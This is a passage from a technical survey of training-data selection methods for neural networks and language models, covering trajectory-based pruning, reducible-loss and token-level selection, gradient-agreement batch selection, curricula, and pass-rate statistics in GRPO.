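Two methods use the entire loss trajectory instead of reducing it to a difficulty score. *SMALLTOLARGE (S2L)* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) aims to select examples with varied trajectories. It fine-tunes a small language model on the data, records each example's loss at intervals, and clusters examples with similar loss curves (into 100 groups in the mathematics experiments). It then goes through the groups from smallest to largest, each time dividing the remaining budget equally among the groups left, and draws at random within each group.

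Suppose S2L has to choose 300 examples from groups of 20, 200 and 5,000. An equal split would take 100 from each group, but the first has only 20, so S2L takes all of those and 140 from each of the other two. Random selection would take about 1, 12 and 287. S2L therefore gives small groups far more weight than they have in the original data.

In theory, examples with similar loss curves have similar gradients, so a few from each group can represent the rest. The proof assumes, among other things, that each example's loss curves on the small and large models are similar. Examples with similar curves don't always have similar gradients, because an algebra problem and a geometry problem can be equally hard for a model but change its weights in different ways. In practice, though, most groups consisted largely of one mathematical topic.

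The main test used MathInstruct, a set of 262,040 mathematics examples. S2L used loss curves from a 70-million-parameter model to select training data for a 410-million-parameter model. With 30,000 examples, or 11% of the set, S2L beat training on the full set, while none of the competing selection methods beat random choice. In a test with Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, training on 50,000 examples selected by S2L gave an average accuracy of 55.8% on three tests from the same domain, compared with 52.9% for random selection and 55.1% for the full set. On three tests from outside the domain, the averages were 58.7%, 55.3% and 60.3%, respectively.

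S2L also beat random selection at summarising radiology reports. These gains are real, but in the mathematics experiments above every model trained for as many steps as three passes over the full data would take. With 30,000 examples, that means about 26 passes.

Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy (2025), in *Coresets from Trajectories*, look instead for examples whose loss falls when the loss on new data falls. They train a network on the full training set and record the loss on every training and held-out image after each epoch. Each training image's score, called the correlation of loss differences (CLD), is the correlation between the epoch-to-epoch changes in its loss and the average changes in loss for held-out images of the same class. They keep the highest-scoring images in each class.

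To score the three photographs tabulated earlier, suppose the average held-out loss over the five epochs is 0.80, 0.50, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.33, so it changes by −0.30, −0.10, −0.05 and −0.02. The easy photograph's loss also falls mostly at the start, and its CLD is 0.99. The ambiguous photograph's loss goes up and down, and its CLD is 0.50. The mislabelled photograph's loss falls fastest at the end, as the network memorises it, and its CLD is −0.94. CLD thus rejects suspicious labels without rejecting every hard image, because an image with a high loss still scores well if its loss falls most when the held-out loss does.

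On ImageNet, with the network ResNet-18, CLD beat random selection at nearly every size, though the lead shrank as more data remained:

| Share of ImageNet kept | Random | EL2N | CLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9 | 15.2 | 15.9 |
| 5% | 39.8 | 40.4 | 46.5 |
| 10% | 51.2 | 45.2 | 53.8 |
| 50% | 64.1 | 59.5 | 65.8 |
| 70% | 68.8 | 64.2 | 68.9 |

When Nagaraj and colleagues trained on half of CIFAR-100, choosing the data with CLD gave 46.2% accuracy, compared with 43.2% for random selection and 49.0% for a method that balances difficulty and diversity. Training on the full dataset gave 69.9%. CLD was 2.8 points behind the balancing method, so their claim that it stays within 1% of methods that need more compute doesn't hold throughout their results.

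CLD also inherits the biases of its held-out set. Filling that set with atypical images, many of which are mislabeled, made the selected subsets give lower accuracy at every subset size. A held-out set that matched the original mix of typical and atypical images was the most reliable.

### Fine-tuning language models

Difficulty scores have had less success with language models. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) used two fine-tuning sets of millions of examples to test methods in which a model scores its own data. Nearly all of the methods struggled to beat random selection by a significant margin. The comparisons also suggested that choosing diverse examples matters more than choosing only high-quality ones.

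Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five difficulty scores and looked for the reason. The first, perplexity, is e raised to the average loss per token. The second and third, mean confidence and variability, are borrowed from classification, but use the average probability per token of the correct answer instead of the probability of a label. The fourth measures how much certain gradients vary over training. The fifth compares two fine-tuned copies of the model, one trained only on blank inputs, and counts an example as hard if having the question barely helps the model predict the answer.

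They computed the scores for two models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and common sense: Social IQa, CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA. They then fine-tuned the models on the hardest questions, keeping between 1% and 75% of each set. Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best. No score was best on all three sets. Variability did well on Social IQa, and gradient variance did well on the other two. Most methods, including random selection, came close to full-data accuracy with half the data.

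To measure coverage, Pandia and colleagues grouped the training examples by the model's representations of them before fine-tuning, then compared each group's share of the subset with its share of the full data. Random subsets matched the full data best in every setting. Models trained on subsets with poorer coverage tended to be less accurate, with correlations between mismatch and accuracy ranging from −0.71 to −0.90 across methods and subset sizes.

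Those correlations overstate the effect of coverage because they combine subsets of different sizes, and a 1% sample both covers less and gives the model less to learn from than a 75% sample. Pandia and colleagues tested coverage more directly by sorting the data into 500 groups and taking one example at random from each. On the three question sets, this generally beat selecting by difficulty score but only about matched random selection, as one would expect if random samples already cover a narrow dataset well. Taking the example with the highest perplexity from each group instead did not improve results and sometimes made them worse.

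Tülu 3, a mixture of instructions from many fields, left more room for improvement. Pandia and colleagues took 50,000 of its examples, fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on subsets of five sizes, and tested general knowledge, reasoning and Python programming. Selection for coverage beat random selection in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied one and lost three. It lost by a wide margin on programming with 5% of the data, scoring 31.8% against 36.5% for random selection.

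In the smallest subsets, with 1% of the data, choosing difficult examples worked much worse than choosing at random. The model scored 47.4% on the reasoning test after training on randomly selected examples, 11.5% after training on the highest-perplexity examples and 7.5% after training on the most variable ones.

Zhang and Gross (2026), in *PPL-Factory*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since they report that 10% of the data, chosen by perplexity, can beat the full set. For mathematics problems, they compute the model's loss on the worked solution and on the final answer before any fine-tuning, and combine the two with more weight on the solution. To keep 10%, they take a pool twice that size from the middle of the ranking and draw half of it at random. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems, with Llama models of three sizes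 already trained to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Test and model size | All data | Random 10% | Highest-perplexity 10% | PPL-Factory 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1B | 39.9 | 35.9 | 31.9 | 36.3 |
| GSM8K, 3B | 61.9 | 62.6 | 59.9 | 62.8 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 71.4 | 64.7 | 58.8 | 67.3 |
| MATH, 1B | 19.4 | 19.8 | 21.0 | 21.8 |
| MATH, 3B | 27.2 | 28.8 | 29.0 | 32.0 |
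| MATH, 8B | 36.2 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 35.6 |

PPL-Factory and random selection beat full-data training in the same three of the six settings, so part of the gain seems to come from fine-tuning on less data, whichever examples it includes. PPL-Factory's lead over random selection is between 0.2 and 3.2 points. Some of that lead may be noise, because Zhang and Gross report both 67.3% and 70.2% for the 8B model on GSM8K, in different comparisons.

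The two papers are easier to reconcile when each method is compared with random selection. Pandia and colleagues select the hardest-ranked examples. In Zhang and Gross's experiments, too, this did worse than random selection on GSM8K at every model size. PPL-Factory avoids both ends of the ranking and keeps a random draw. The draw appears to matter, because taking the examples nearest the median perplexity did worse than random selection in four of the six settings.

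The tasks also differ. A worked solution has many tokens, so its average loss may be a better measure of difficulty than the loss on a short multiple-choice answer. On MATH, even the highest-perplexity examples narrowly beat random selection for the two smaller models. Testing PPL-Factory's middle band on the three question sets would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the selection rule.

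### When scoring pays for itself

Suppose training one model on all the data costs C, scoring the data costs S, and pruning keeps a fraction f. If M models train on the same subset for the usual number of epochs, pruning saves compute when

S < M(1 − f)C

Nagaraj and colleagues count operations for an ImageNet example in which ResNet-18 supplies the scores and the larger ResNet-50 trains on the subset. Training ResNet-50 on the full data takes about 2,800 × 10^15 operations. Computing EL2N scores with ten ResNet-50 networks takes 3,112 × 10^15, more than the training it is meant to shorten. CLD takes about 625 × 10^15.

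Keeping 80% of the images with CLD brings the total for one ResNet-50 to about 2,865, slightly more than training on everything, and accuracy falls from 75.8% to 75.0%. The method saves compute only once a second model is trained on the same subset. Using only the first half of the scoring run would save compute with the first model, and this barely changed accuracy in tests with ResNet-18.

Beating random selection is harder, because the compute used for scoring could instead be used to train on more data. Selecting 10% of ImageNet with CLD and training on it takes about as much compute as training on a random 32%. In the ResNet-18 experiments, a random 30% gave 60.9% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for CLD's 10%. For a single model, using the compute to train on more random images is probably better than using it to select a smaller set.

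Scoring can take much less compute in language-model fine-tuning. By Pandia and colleagues' operation counts, computing perplexity takes one-ninth as much compute as a full fine-tuning run of three epochs, because it needs only one forward pass (computing the model's outputs without updating its weights). Their coverage method also needs one forward pass, plus the clustering. Confidence, variability and gradient variance each take as much compute as one full run, and the score that uses blank inputs takes as much as two. Pruning with any of these four scores therefore can't save compute if only one model is trained on the pruned data, however few examples are kept.

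If PPL-Factory's fine-tuning also lasts three epochs, its 10% subset should be compared with a random 21%. It still beats a random 20%, the nearest reported size, in all six settings, by 0.2 to 4.4 points. *SubZeroCore* (2025) selects data for coverage and density without a training run.

S2L saves compute by scoring examples with a small model. A training run with a 70-million-parameter scorer takes about a hundredth of the compute of one with a 7-billion-parameter target. When Yang and colleagues kept half of MathInstruct and left the number of epochs unchanged, training time halved. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, matched its full-data averages on tests from inside and outside the training domain. Llama-2-7B gained 1.4 points on the in-domain tests but lost 5.7 on the out-of-domain ones. These results don't include a random half for comparison, and on the three question sets of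 Pandia and colleagues, training on a random half came close to full-data accuracy.

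## Can current loss tell which examples to train on next?

Selection by current loss happens batch by batch, whereas pruning fixes the training set in advance. An example skipped in one epoch can therefore return later if its loss rises again. Current loss alone is a poor guide, because mislabelled and very unusual examples keep a high loss. Subtracting the loss of a reference model largely corrects this, but scoring the candidates takes so much compute that ordinary training often does as well in the same time.

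### Why the highest losses mislead

The simplest rule is to train on the examples with the highest current loss. Loshchilov and Hutter (2015), in *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks*, ranked all examples by their latest known loss, from highest to lowest, and made the probability of choosing an example fall exponentially with its rank. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this made training about five times as fast.

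Selective-Backprop, introduced by Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019) in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, computes every example's loss but skips most of the gradients for examples with low losses. This saves time because computing a loss takes much less work than computing a gradient. The method trains on an example with probability q^β, where q is the share of recent losses that the example's loss exceeds. With β = 2, the probability is 81% at the 90th percentile and 1% at the 10th. On three image datasets, the method reached target error rates up to 3.5 times as fast as standard training.

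When some labels are wrong, choosing the examples with the highest loss can harm the model by favouring mislabelled ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 bird photographs, the 100 with the highest losses would include all 90 mislabelled ones. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) randomly changed 10% of the labels in image datasets and found that high-loss selection picked far more of the examples with changed labels than uniform sampling did.

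Correctly labelled outliers are a subtler problem. Learning one improves few predictions on new data. Mindermann and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-100 with all the images from 20 classes and only 6% of those from the other 80. High-loss selection chose more images from the rare classes than uniform sampling did, although each common class was 17 times as likely to appear in the test set as each rare class.

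### When errors deserve extra weight

Training more on rare examples makes sense if the goal is to do well on every group instead of on average. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, studied datasets in which a shortcut works for most examples and fails for a minority. In one of them, waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land, so a network learns to rely on the background and misclassifies waterbirds on land. Their method has two stages:

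1. Train a network for a limited number of steps and list the training examples it misclassifies.
2. Train a final network on data that contains each listed example λ times and every other example once.

If 50 of 1,000 waterbirds are on land and the list contains exactly those 50, λ = 19 gives the two backgrounds equal weight. The first stage has to stop early, because a network that has memorised the whole training set makes no errors to list.

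Just Train Twice raised accuracy on the worst group by an average of 16.2 points across two image and two text datasets, while overall accuracy fell by 4.2 points. This closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and a method that knows the group of every training example. Just Train Twice still needs group labels on a small validation set to choose λ and the length of the first stage. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, later reported better results by training the feature extractor and the final classification layer on separate parts of the data.

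The list of errors can include both waterbirds on land and landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds, with no way to tell them apart, so the second stage repeats both. The method therefore suits datasets where more of the errors come from rare groups than from wrong labels. Liu and colleagues also tested picking the highest-loss examples afresh in every batch, which gave much lower accuracy on the worst-performing group than using their fixed list.

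### Reducible loss

Mindermann and colleagues wanted to find the candidate that would most reduce the loss on held-out data if the model trained on it. Trying every candidate would take far too long, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. Let D be the data the model has already seen, H the held-out data, and (x, y) a candidate input and its label. Then

log p(H | D, x, y) = log p(y | x, D, H) + log p(H | D) − log p(y | x, D)

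The middle term is the same for every candidate. Since the loss is −log p, the best candidate is the one with the largest difference between two losses:

reducible loss = loss of the current model − loss of a model that has also seen the held-out data

In other words, a candidate helps the model predict the held-out data exactly as much as the held-out data helps it predict the candidate.

The exact rule would require retraining the second model after every step. Mindermann and colleagues instead train a small reference model once, on the held-out data alone, and call the result RHO-LOSS (reducible holdout loss selection). Three candidates show how it works:

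| Candidate | Current loss | Reference loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Learnable | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Already learnt | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

High-loss selection would take the noisy candidate first. RHO-LOSS takes the learnable one, because the reference model can't predict the noisy label either.

At each step, the method draws a large batch at random and trains on the 10% of examples with the highest reducible loss. The table gives final test accuracy in per cent. Clothing-1M is a set of over a million clothing photographs from the web, many of them mislabelled.

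| Dataset | Uniform sampling | Highest loss | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% random labels | 85 | 28 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54 | 42 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% random labels | 50 | 4 | 60 |
| Clothing-1M | 70 | 65 | 72 |

The setup of the CIFAR comparisons gave RHO-LOSS an advantage. Every method trained on half of the images, but RHO-LOSS also used a reference model trained on the other half, so it drew on 25,000 labels that uniform sampling never used. This advantage probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Mindermann and colleagues got similar speed-ups when they split the training data in two and scored each half with a small model trained on the other. On Clothing-1M, uniform sampling used all the data, including the tenth that trained the reference model, so RHO-LOSS had no extra labels.

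The reference model doesn't have to be very accurate. On Clothing-1M it was right only 62% of the time, yet RHO-LOSS cut training steps by an average factor of 18 across several architectures. Even a weak model has a high loss on most random wrong labels. Systematic errors are harder to detect, because a reference model trained on data with the same errors learns to predict them.

RHO-LOSS also makes rare groups less likely to be selected, whereas Just Train Twice upweights them. A reference model trained on few images of waterbirds on land has a high loss on them, which lowers their reducible loss. Mindermann and colleagues suggest training the reference model on unbiased data when all groups matter equally.

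### From examples to tokens

A useful web page can contain dates, menu text and garbled symbols that a language model gains little from predicting. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) therefore applied reducible loss to individual tokens. They first trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on a further 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss fell on only 26% of them. It stayed low on 51%, where the model had little left to learn, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%.

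The method computes each token's excess loss, which is the current model's loss minus the reference model's. The model still processes the whole text, but only the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss contribute to the gradient (70% for a larger model). On nine mathematics and science tests, average accuracy was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. For the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, the averages were 66.2% and 55.8%.

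Much of this gain probably comes from the reference model's own training data. Lin and colleagues trained it on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics, some written by GPT models and some curated by people. The selectively trained model benefited indirectly from this material, which the ordinarily trained model never saw.

A variant without the curated data supports this explanation. Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the same web pages and kept the tokens that were predictable by two measures, the model's loss and its entropy. This raised average accuracy on six of the tests from 21.5% to 24.8%. With a reference model trained on the curated data, the average on those tests was 44.1%. The two versions also score tokens differently, so the curated data may not account for the entire gap.

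*ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reference model with an earlier version of the model being trained. It scores each token by subtracting the current model's loss from the earlier model's, which favours tokens on which the model has improved. A token whose loss has fallen from 3.0 to 1.8 scores 1.2, while a noisy token whose loss has fallen from 4.0 to 3.9 scores 0.1.

This score measures past progress instead of what remains to be learnt. A token whose loss has fallen from 3.0 to 0.1 scores 2.9, even though the model has nearly learnt it, and a learnable token whose loss hasn't yet changed scores zero. At the start of training, the current and earlier models are identical, so selection is nearly random. Updating the earlier model during training would lower the scores of tokens the model has already learnt. Qin and colleagues also add a second score, which measures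 how strongly the model attends to the prompt when it processes each token of the answer.

The table gives average scores on ten tests for four models fine-tuned on 50,000 instruction examples. Each selection method kept 60% of the answer tokens, or 80% for the largest model.

| Model | All tokens | Random tokens | Rho-1 | ssToken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.4 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
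| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 57.4 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.7 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.5 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 65.8 |

ssToken beat training on all tokens by 0.8 to 2.2 points. On three of the four models, more than half of that gain came from a single test, TyDiQA, which asks questions in many languages. The method's own history thus seems to be a usable but modest signal. Rho-1 gained far less here than in mathematics and fell below ordinary training on Qwen2.5 7B. Its reference model had trained on the best 10,000 examples of the same pool, so it brought in little from outside.

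### Does selection pay under equal compute?

RHO-LOSS saves compute only if it cuts the number of training steps by more than a factor of about 4.3. It computes the loss of ten candidates for every one it trains on, and computing a loss takes about a third of the work of a full training step on that example. Each RHO-LOSS step therefore takes about 1 + 10/3 ≈ 4.3 times the compute of an ordinary one.

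On Clothing-1M, one network trained with RHO-LOSS matched the best accuracy of uniform sampling with 2.7 times less compute, including the compute used to train the reference model. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, RHO-LOSS took 77 epochs instead of 133 to reach 52.5% accuracy, a factor of only 1.7. Mindermann and colleagues propose scoring candidates on extra machines, which saves time but not compute. In language-model pretraining, the reference model also has to score every candidate, and the compute formula in *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) includes this scoring.

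Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, gave each method the same training time on a standard machine. They also made the learning rate fall to its final value by the end of that time in every run. Accuracy usually peaks only then, so comparing a finished fast run with an ordinary run stopped halfway exaggerates the speed-up. They trained BERT, an older language model that predicts blanked-out words, and measured its average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests:

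| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| Selective-Backprop | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 |
| RHO-LOSS | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 |

Neither method lowered the validation loss on any of three text collections, even though the time spent training the reference model and scoring the data with it did not count toward the time limit.

Kaddour and colleagues then ignored the time spent on selection and gave all the methods the same number of steps. RHO-LOSS reached a slightly lower validation loss than ordinary training (2.19 against 2.21) but a lower GLUE score (77.2 against 77.8). Selective-Backprop scored 77.9 on GLUE. Selection time was therefore only part of the problem, since the selected batches brought little benefit even when that time wasn't counted. One likely reason is that training covered less than one full pass through the text,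 so few of the examples were ones the model had already learnt.

This was a test of one small model in 2023, and it doesn't cover token selection or fine-tuning. The compute needed for scoring is still a problem, though. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that chooses fine-tuning data by comparing each candidate's gradient with gradients from the target task. Scoring about 197,000 candidates took between 97% and 99.7% of the combined compute for scoring and fine-tuning. The paper's replacement method uses only the gradient of the model's output layer, which needs no backward pass through the model, and cuts scoring compute by a factor of 9.7. By these figures, scoring would still take at least three times as much compute as fine-tuning.

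Token selection saves no compute per step either, because the model still has to process the skipped tokens as context for the others. Qin and colleagues report that ssToken takes slightly longer than ordinary fine-tuning, while Rho-1 also needs time to train its reference model.

### Leave-one-out gradient matching

A training step uses the average gradient of a batch, which is a noisy estimate of the average over all possible data. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) selects examples to make this estimate more accurate, without held-out data or a reference model.

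Earlier methods chose a subset whose combined gradient matched that of the whole batch. This can't improve on the whole batch, and it also favours noisy examples, because each example's own gradient is part of the target. Suppose three examples in a batch of four have the gradient (1, 0) and a mislabelled one has (0, 4). The dot product of two gradients measures how far they agree. Its average over the whole batch, including the example itself, is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75 for each good example and (0 + 0 + 0 + 16)/4 = 4 for the mislabelled one. If each example is compared only with the other three, the average is 0.67 for each good example and 0 for the mislabelled one.

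The leave-one-out method, called LOOM, uses the second comparison. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradients of 128 candidates, scaled as the training algorithm will scale them.
2. Average each candidate's dot products with the other 127.
3. Build up a weighted subset of at most 64, favouring candidates that agree with the rest without duplicating those already chosen.
4. Update the model with the weighted average of their gradients.

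Discarding half of a batch helps only if some gradients are much noisier than others. Suppose all B examples carry the same signal, but half have noise variance 1 and half have 9. Averaging all of them gives a variance of 5/B, while averaging only the cleaner half gives 2/B. If the variances are 1 and 2 instead, the whole batch gives 1.5/B and the cleaner half still gives 2/B, so discarding examples increases the noise. Chen and colleagues derive an index that must exceed 2 for half a batch to work better than the whole. The index is 5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. In real fine-tuning batches, they estimated values between 2 and 6.

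They fine-tuned two language models on four tasks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

| Examples used per step | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| Random 64 | 52.6 | 66.8 |
| 64 with the highest loss | 52.8 | 67.0 |
| 64 chosen by RHO-LOSS | 53.7 | 68.0 |
| 64 chosen by LOOM | 56.5 | 70.9 |

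High-loss selection barely beat random selection, and RHO-LOSS did not match training on the full batch. When Chen and colleagues put each example back into its own target, LOOM's average on Llama fell from 56.5% to 53.7%, which is strong evidence for their diagnosis. Reweighting all 128 examples instead of choosing 64 gave 56.6%, so the gain comes from giving noisy examples less weight and doesn't require discarding any.

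LOOM computes every gradient, so each step takes about 5% longer than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues report that it still reached the final accuracy of full-batch training in 60% of the time full-batch training took. When they paired 20% of the training prompts with the wrong response, those examples made up 43.6% of the examples selected by highest loss and 3.6% of those selected by LOOM.

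The method depends on agreement within the batch, so it can underweight rare but valid examples. When Chen and colleagues pooled the four training sets, the method underweighted the smallest, which made up 5% of the data. Comparing examples only with others from the same source fixed this, but it requires knowing each example's source. Agreement also offers little protection when many examples share the same error.

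### Effects on later learning

Data selection that works well for one task may leave a model worse prepared for the next. Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use a simple example to explain how this can happen. Suppose a step along (1, 0) improves the current task fastest and a step along (0, 1) improves the next one fastest. Steps of (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) improve the current task equally, but the second makes the next task harder. A selection rule that measures only current progress scores both steps the same.

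The argument shows that harm is possible, but not that high-loss selection causes it. It would do so only if the chosen examples also pushed the model repeatedly in directions that hurt later tasks. The paper reports experiments in which this happens, but it doesn't name the model and describes the main results as reflecting "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics". The results are weak evidence because it is unclear whether they come from real training runs.

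Results from real training runs are mixed. Llama-2-7B lost accuracy outside the training domain when trained on the half of the data that S2L selected, but LOOM's gains on school word problems carried over to two other sets of math problems. Both results come from testing on questions that differed from the training data after a single stage of training, so neither shows how selection affects learning a second task.

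Selecting examples during training partly protects against forgetting within a stage. If the model forgets an example, the example's current loss rises while its reference loss stays the same, so RHO-LOSS becomes more likely to choose it again. This protection ends when the next stage begins, unless the earlier examples stay among the candidates.

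## Do curricula driven by a model's own confidence or success rate work?

A curriculum is a rule that sets the order or frequency of training examples, usually from easy to hard. The model's own loss, confidence or success rate can measure difficulty. With clean labels and enough training, easy-to-hard order usually makes little difference to final accuracy. Success rates are more useful in reinforcement learning, where a problem the model always solves or always fails gives no training signal, but the most careful tests there found gains of only a point or two, which shrank with longer training.

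### Self-paced learning

Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010) introduced self-paced learning in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*. It reverses high-loss selection, because the model starts with the examples it already fits best. Each example i has a loss ℓ_i, which depends on the weights, and a switch v_i, which is 1 if the example is in the current training set and 0 if it isn't. Training looks for the weights and switches that minimise

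Σ v_i·ℓ_i − τ·Σ v_i

plus a penalty on large weights. Without the second term, the best solution would be to leave out every example.

With the weights fixed, including example i changes the total by ℓ_i − τ, so the total is lowest when the algorithm includes exactly those examples whose loss is below τ. The algorithm alternates between choosing examples and updating the weights, and gradually raises τ until every example is included.

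After the first epoch, the easy, ambiguous and mislabelled photographs from the earlier example have losses of 0.36, 0.92 and 2.30. A threshold of 0.5 admits only the easy photograph, and a threshold of 1 also admits the ambiguous one. The mislabelled photograph stays out until the threshold exceeds its loss.

Substituting the best switches into the formula gives Σ min(ℓ_i, τ), apart from a constant. Each term is flat above τ, so an example with a higher loss contributes no gradient. This protects the model from wrong labels, but it also excludes a correctly labelled photograph of an unusual bird, whose loss then falls only if training on other birds helps. The model may never learn that bird if τ stops rising early, but if τ keeps rising, the model trains on the wrong labels too.

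### Small-loss selection and co-teaching

Small-loss selection applies the same idea to noisy labels but ends up training on only part of the data. It relies on networks memorising wrong labels late in training. The network starts by training on every example. Over the first few epochs, the method leaves out more of the highest-loss examples in each batch, until the share that remains is roughly the share of labels thought to be correct.

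A network that selects its own low-loss training examples can reinforce its errors. If it fits a wrong label early, the loss on that example falls, so the network selects the example again and fits the label more firmly. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) therefore trains two networks with different starting weights. In every batch, each network selects its lowest-loss examples, and the other network trains on them. A mislabelled example that only one network selects therefore doesn't directly update that network. If each network selected 10% of the mislabelled examples and their errors were independent, both would select the same example only 1% of the time.

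In one test on CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues changed 45% of the labels in each class to one other class. Co-teaching raised accuracy from about 50% to about 73%. Correct labels still had a narrow majority in every class, so the networks could learn them first. If most labels in a class were wrong in the same way, both networks would learn the error early, and exchanging examples wouldn't help. The networks also become more alike during training, which makes the exchange less effective at protecting them from wrong labels.

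### Does the order itself matter?

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2021) compared thousands of orderings of image datasets in *When Do Curricula Work?*. The orderings were easy to hard, hard to easy or random, and all of them started with a small pool of images that grew during training. On standard benchmarks, the random orderings did as well as the sorted ones or better, so any benefit came from the growing pool. Easy-to-hard order did help when training time was short or labels were noisy.

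Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found that no training order had a consistent advantage on reasoning problems across models and puzzles, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. A curriculum seems more likely to help with such problems, because hard ones combine the steps of easy ones. The researchers generated arithmetic and logic puzzles whose difficulty they could set exactly, for example by the number of inference steps. They trained models on the easier levels and tested them on harder ones, with the same number of gradient steps for every schedule. After GRPO training on problems with one to five steps, Llama 3.2 1B solved 27% of problems with eleven or more steps when the training order was random and 28% when it was easy to hard, up from 3% before training. These are final accuracies, so a curriculum might still have sped up learning.

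In language-model pretraining, the model usually sees each passage only once, so order might matter more. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens. Every run used the same passages, either in random order or sorted by one of three scores: the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. The scores come from outside the model, but their average correlations with trained models' loss were 0.62, 0.73 and 0.76. Low-scoring passages were therefore mostly easy for models to predict, and many were code or lists.

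Sorting helped the smallest models. When the data came in random order, their loss fell and then rose again late in training. In models of up to 160 million parameters, a few directions also came to dominate the matrix that turns representations into token scores, a sign that a small model has reached its capacity. The sorted runs largely avoided this. At 410 million parameters the differences nearly disappeared, and a comparison at one billion showed only small ones.

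Elgaar and Amiri also reversed the verb ordering for a 31-million-parameter model, which removed much of the ordering's accuracy advantage, so the direction mattered in that run. But sorting also changes when each subject appears. The word-frequency order, for instance, puts much of the code early and many web pages late, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this timing from that of difficulty. On grammar tests, averaged over the five smaller models, the verb ordering raised accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 points, while the frequency ordering lowered it on another by about 14.

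Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, propose that the best order depends on how training at one level of difficulty affects the others. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on level i. A small step of size η on level j changes the loss on level i by about −η·g_i·g_j, whereas a step on level i itself changes it by −η·g_i·g_i. The ratio is the relative transfer from j to i:

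Re(i, j) = (g_i·g_j) / (g_i·g_i)

Suppose the loss gradient is (1, 0) on easy problems and (0.8, 2) on hard ones. A step on the hard problems then lowers the easy loss 80% as much as a step on the easy problems would, but a step on the easy problems lowers the hard loss only 17% as much as a step on the hard ones would. The model can therefore move on to hard problems without getting worse at easy ones. If the transfer to easy problems were close to zero, it would need to keep training on easy problems too.

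Ding and Ye fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on three tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three fixed schedules and for a method that adjusts the mixture according to the measured transfer:

| Task | Easy to hard | Half easy to hard, half random | Random | Adjusted by transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5 | 19.0 | 16.4 | 23.1 |
| School mathematics (iGSM) | 35.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 42.8 |
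| Programming (KodCode) | 58.0 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 61.9 |

Among the three fixed schedules, easy-to-hard did best on Sudoku, half-random on mathematics and fully random on programming. Transfer from the hardest level to the easier ones was strong for Sudoku and much weaker for the other two tasks. This fits the easy-to-hard schedule's success on Sudoku but doesn't explain the other two results. The adjusted mixture did better than the fixed schedules on all three tasks, but it has several settings that they lack.

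### Pass rate and silent groups

In reinforcement learning with a checker, the pass rate gives a direct measure of how hard a problem is for the current model. Let the reward R be 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one, with pass rate p. The mean of R is p. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, R² equals R, so the mean of R² is also p. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

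Var(R) = p − p² = p(1 − p)

Its slope, 1 − 2p, is zero at p = ½, which is why the variance peaks there.

GRPO gets no signal from a group whose rollouts all receive the same reward. With eight rollouts, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, shown in the last column:

| Pass rate | Variance of the reward | Chance that all eight agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
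| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 0.98 or 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.85 |

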